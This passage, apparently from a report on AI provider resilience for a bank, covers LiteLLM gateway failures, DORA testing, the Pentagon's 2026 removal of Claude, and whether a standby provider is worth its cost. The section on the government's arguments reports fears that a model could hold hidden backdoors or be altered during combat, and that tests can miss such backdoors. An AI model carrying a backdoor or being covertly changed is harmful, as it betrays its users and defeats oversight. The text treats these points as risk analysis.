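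The bank would have stayed within its 30-minute limit, but only just when the provider was slow, because the gateway's alarm counted errors and did not measure waiting times. A test that only switched the provider off would have missed both this problem and the lost conversations.

DORA requires most firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year, including switches to backup systems. That is not often enough for a gateway that changes every few weeks. The bank can run the fault-injection tests automatically on each new gateway version, and repeat the full exercise only once a year and whenever the model changes.

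### Two LiteLLM faults on the backup path

On 24 February 2026, LiteLLM reported a fault similar to the bank's lost conversations. Some customers spread their requests to an OpenAI service across several accounts or cloud regions. The service's replies can include encrypted items, such as a record of the model's reasoning, which the customer sends back with the next question. Only the organisation that created an item can decrypt it. When the gateway sent a follow-up question to an account in a different organisation, the service couldn't verify the item and rejected the request.

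The first question in a conversation always worked, so a test made up of single questions would have passed. The customers were balancing load, but an emergency switch to a second account would have caused the same failure. The application can avoid this by keeping its own plain-text copy of each conversation and leaving out the encrypted items when it changes accounts. The new account then lacks the earlier reasoning but has everything the customer and the assistant wrote.

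In September, retries brought down the LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM keeps a list of failed attempts for each request and adds a record to it after each failure. A one-line change on 24 August passed each new record through a function that hides passwords. The record contained a link to the list, and the function copied the whole list into the record, so the records roughly doubled in size with every retry. A one-kilobyte record that doubles 25 times takes up about 34 gigabytes.

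This caused serious harm only when Redis, a fast data store that the gateway's servers share, was also unreachable. An error handler then wrote the whole record into the log for every request. One business customer had both problems at once from 7 to 9 September. One gateway process grew to 61 gigabytes, the operating system killed gateway processes dozens of times, and users got thousands of errors.

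LiteLLM fixed the growth on 3 September in the code for a later version, but on 5 September it marked version 1.100.0 as stable without the fix. It released a repaired version on 9 September. The bank's one-week wait would have kept it from adopting the faulty release, but only because another customer found the fault first.

LiteLLM knows of one customer affected by the September fault, so the fault is weak evidence of how often backups fail. It is more useful for showing that the code that handles failures is a place to look for problems. That code runs rarely, and teams often test it with one fault at a time, whereas a real incident can take out several parts together. LiteLLM had a related problem in April, when its database stopped responding and the gateway froze for 30 to 120 seconds while trying to reconnect. The gateway missed its health checks, so the software that supervises the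 servers shut it down, turning a brief database fault into a full outage.

### The Defense Department's break with Anthropic

A gateway can't switch providers automatically when a government orders the removal of one that still works. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses".

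*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the main account of what followed. The table adds later events from the sources named below it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments like Defense; Hegseth announces a "supply-chain risk" label and bars military contractors from any business with the company |
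| 4 March | Anthropic receives the formal notice |
| 5 March | The department's technology chief orders Claude's removal within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks the measures |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation before it |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most claims |
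| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the department's decision by 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

There were two cases because the department used two laws. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* describes two letters Anthropic received on 4 March. One relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the department exclude suppliers from sensitive national-security systems. The other relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal technology purchases, and challenges to actions under that section go to the appeals court. According to Lawfare, the only earlier publicly reported use of these powers was against Acronis, a Swiss security firm, and no American company was known to have been designated this way before.

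The two rulings reached different results, and both concern powers that courts had hardly examined before. Together, they let the department keep Claude out of its own systems but not punish contractors for unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded in California that no statute supported that wider ban. Morse (2026) reports in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that, as of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and expects that it will.

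### How long the replacement took

Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months, and the 180-day period in the March order ended on 1 September. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department would move its classified work off Anthropic within weeks.

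The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude, about five weeks after its target. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which relays the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. One was Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform run by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using Claude, despite its budget, a direct order and several willing suppliers.

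Civilian agencies switched Claude off much faster. The personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But replacing a model takes more work than switching it off. On 2 March the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work they would have done in advance when preparing an exit plan.

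Users outside government complained about the disruption. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court of "workflows thrown into disarray" and said members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. Some members would have to re-engineer their products. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the US drug regulator, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts. These accounts come from Anthropic and groups that supported it in court, and they describe problems for contractors more than for soldiers. On quality, Anthropic said its government customers had given it only positive feedback, and Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

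The first injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, so companies that wanted to keep their military contracts had to plan for a switch in less time than that, without waiting for the courts to decide what was lawful. The bank could also have to switch quickly if a regulator or a large corporate client objected to its provider. Its exit plan should list every place where it uses the provider's models, including inside products it buys from others. The ticketing company, for example, may use the same model to summarise tickets.

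### The arguments, and two meanings of "supply-chain risk"

The government argued that a private company shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. It also said it couldn't trust Anthropic not to interfere with its models. In a March memo, an under secretary warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat, and that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, the government's lawyer cited an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations and said the department had to act quickly.

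The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude presented a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

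Anthropic replied that the department could simply have stopped buying from it, and that it had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the department and its contractors tested every new version before use. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

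The California judge found that the department had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited as evidence an e-mail of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which the same under secretary told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, had called the decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

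In a threat model, a supply-chain risk is any way an outside component or its maker could harm the system, including by accident. Section 3252 defines it more narrowly, as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. An official can designate a supplier as a risk based on a judgement about the supplier, even if the product has no fault. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The designation is therefore not evidence that Claude has a backdoor, and the bank shouldn't treat it as a test result.

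The government is right that tests can miss a backdoor in a new version of a model. But this is true of every supplier's models, so it doesn't justify the department excluding one company while buying from its competitors. The case for exclusion depends on whether Anthropic was less trustworthy than its competitors, and the judges disagreed about that.

The bank has more reason than the department to worry about a supplier switching off a model, because the bank's model runs on the provider's servers. The department, which later played down this worry, had copies that Anthropic couldn't reach.

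### Is a second provider worth it?

The main objection to a standby is that it costs money and creates new ways to fail. A second hosted provider needs a contract, a key, a security review and its own version of the prompts. It also receives customers' questions and has its own sub-suppliers. An attacker could force a switch to it by using up the bank's quota. The switching software can also cause an outage by itself, as the September fault shows.

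The bank expects six outages a year at £20,000 each. If a standby and its tests cost £40,000 a year, they break even if they prevent two of the six. This estimate leaves out the cost of a sudden permanent loss, which would favour the standby, and the cost of faults in the standby, which would count against it. The bank can improve the estimate after a year of recorded tests.

The extra exposure depends on how the bank uses the standby. If the first provider has six four-hour outages a year, the second handles customers' questions for 24 hours, or about 0.3% of the time. If tests use made-up customers, a thief who stole the second provider's records would find far fewer real conversations than at the first. Limited use doesn't protect the bank if an attacker forces the switch, so the standby still needs the same limits on keys and tools.

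If the bank reaches both providers through one gateway, a gateway fault cuts off both. Staff should either include a test in which the gateway is down and the application contacts the standby directly, or accept the phone line as the backup for that case.

For short outages, the bank may not need a second model. The application could search the policy documents, show the customer the relevant passage and offer to open a ticket. This involves no new provider, and ordinary software tests can cover most of it. DORA requires firms to consider alternatives, but it doesn't require two live providers. To prepare for losing its provider permanently, the bank could choose a second one, agree the contract terms and run the 680 questions on the second provider's model once a year. It would not send that provider any customer data until the replacement was needed.
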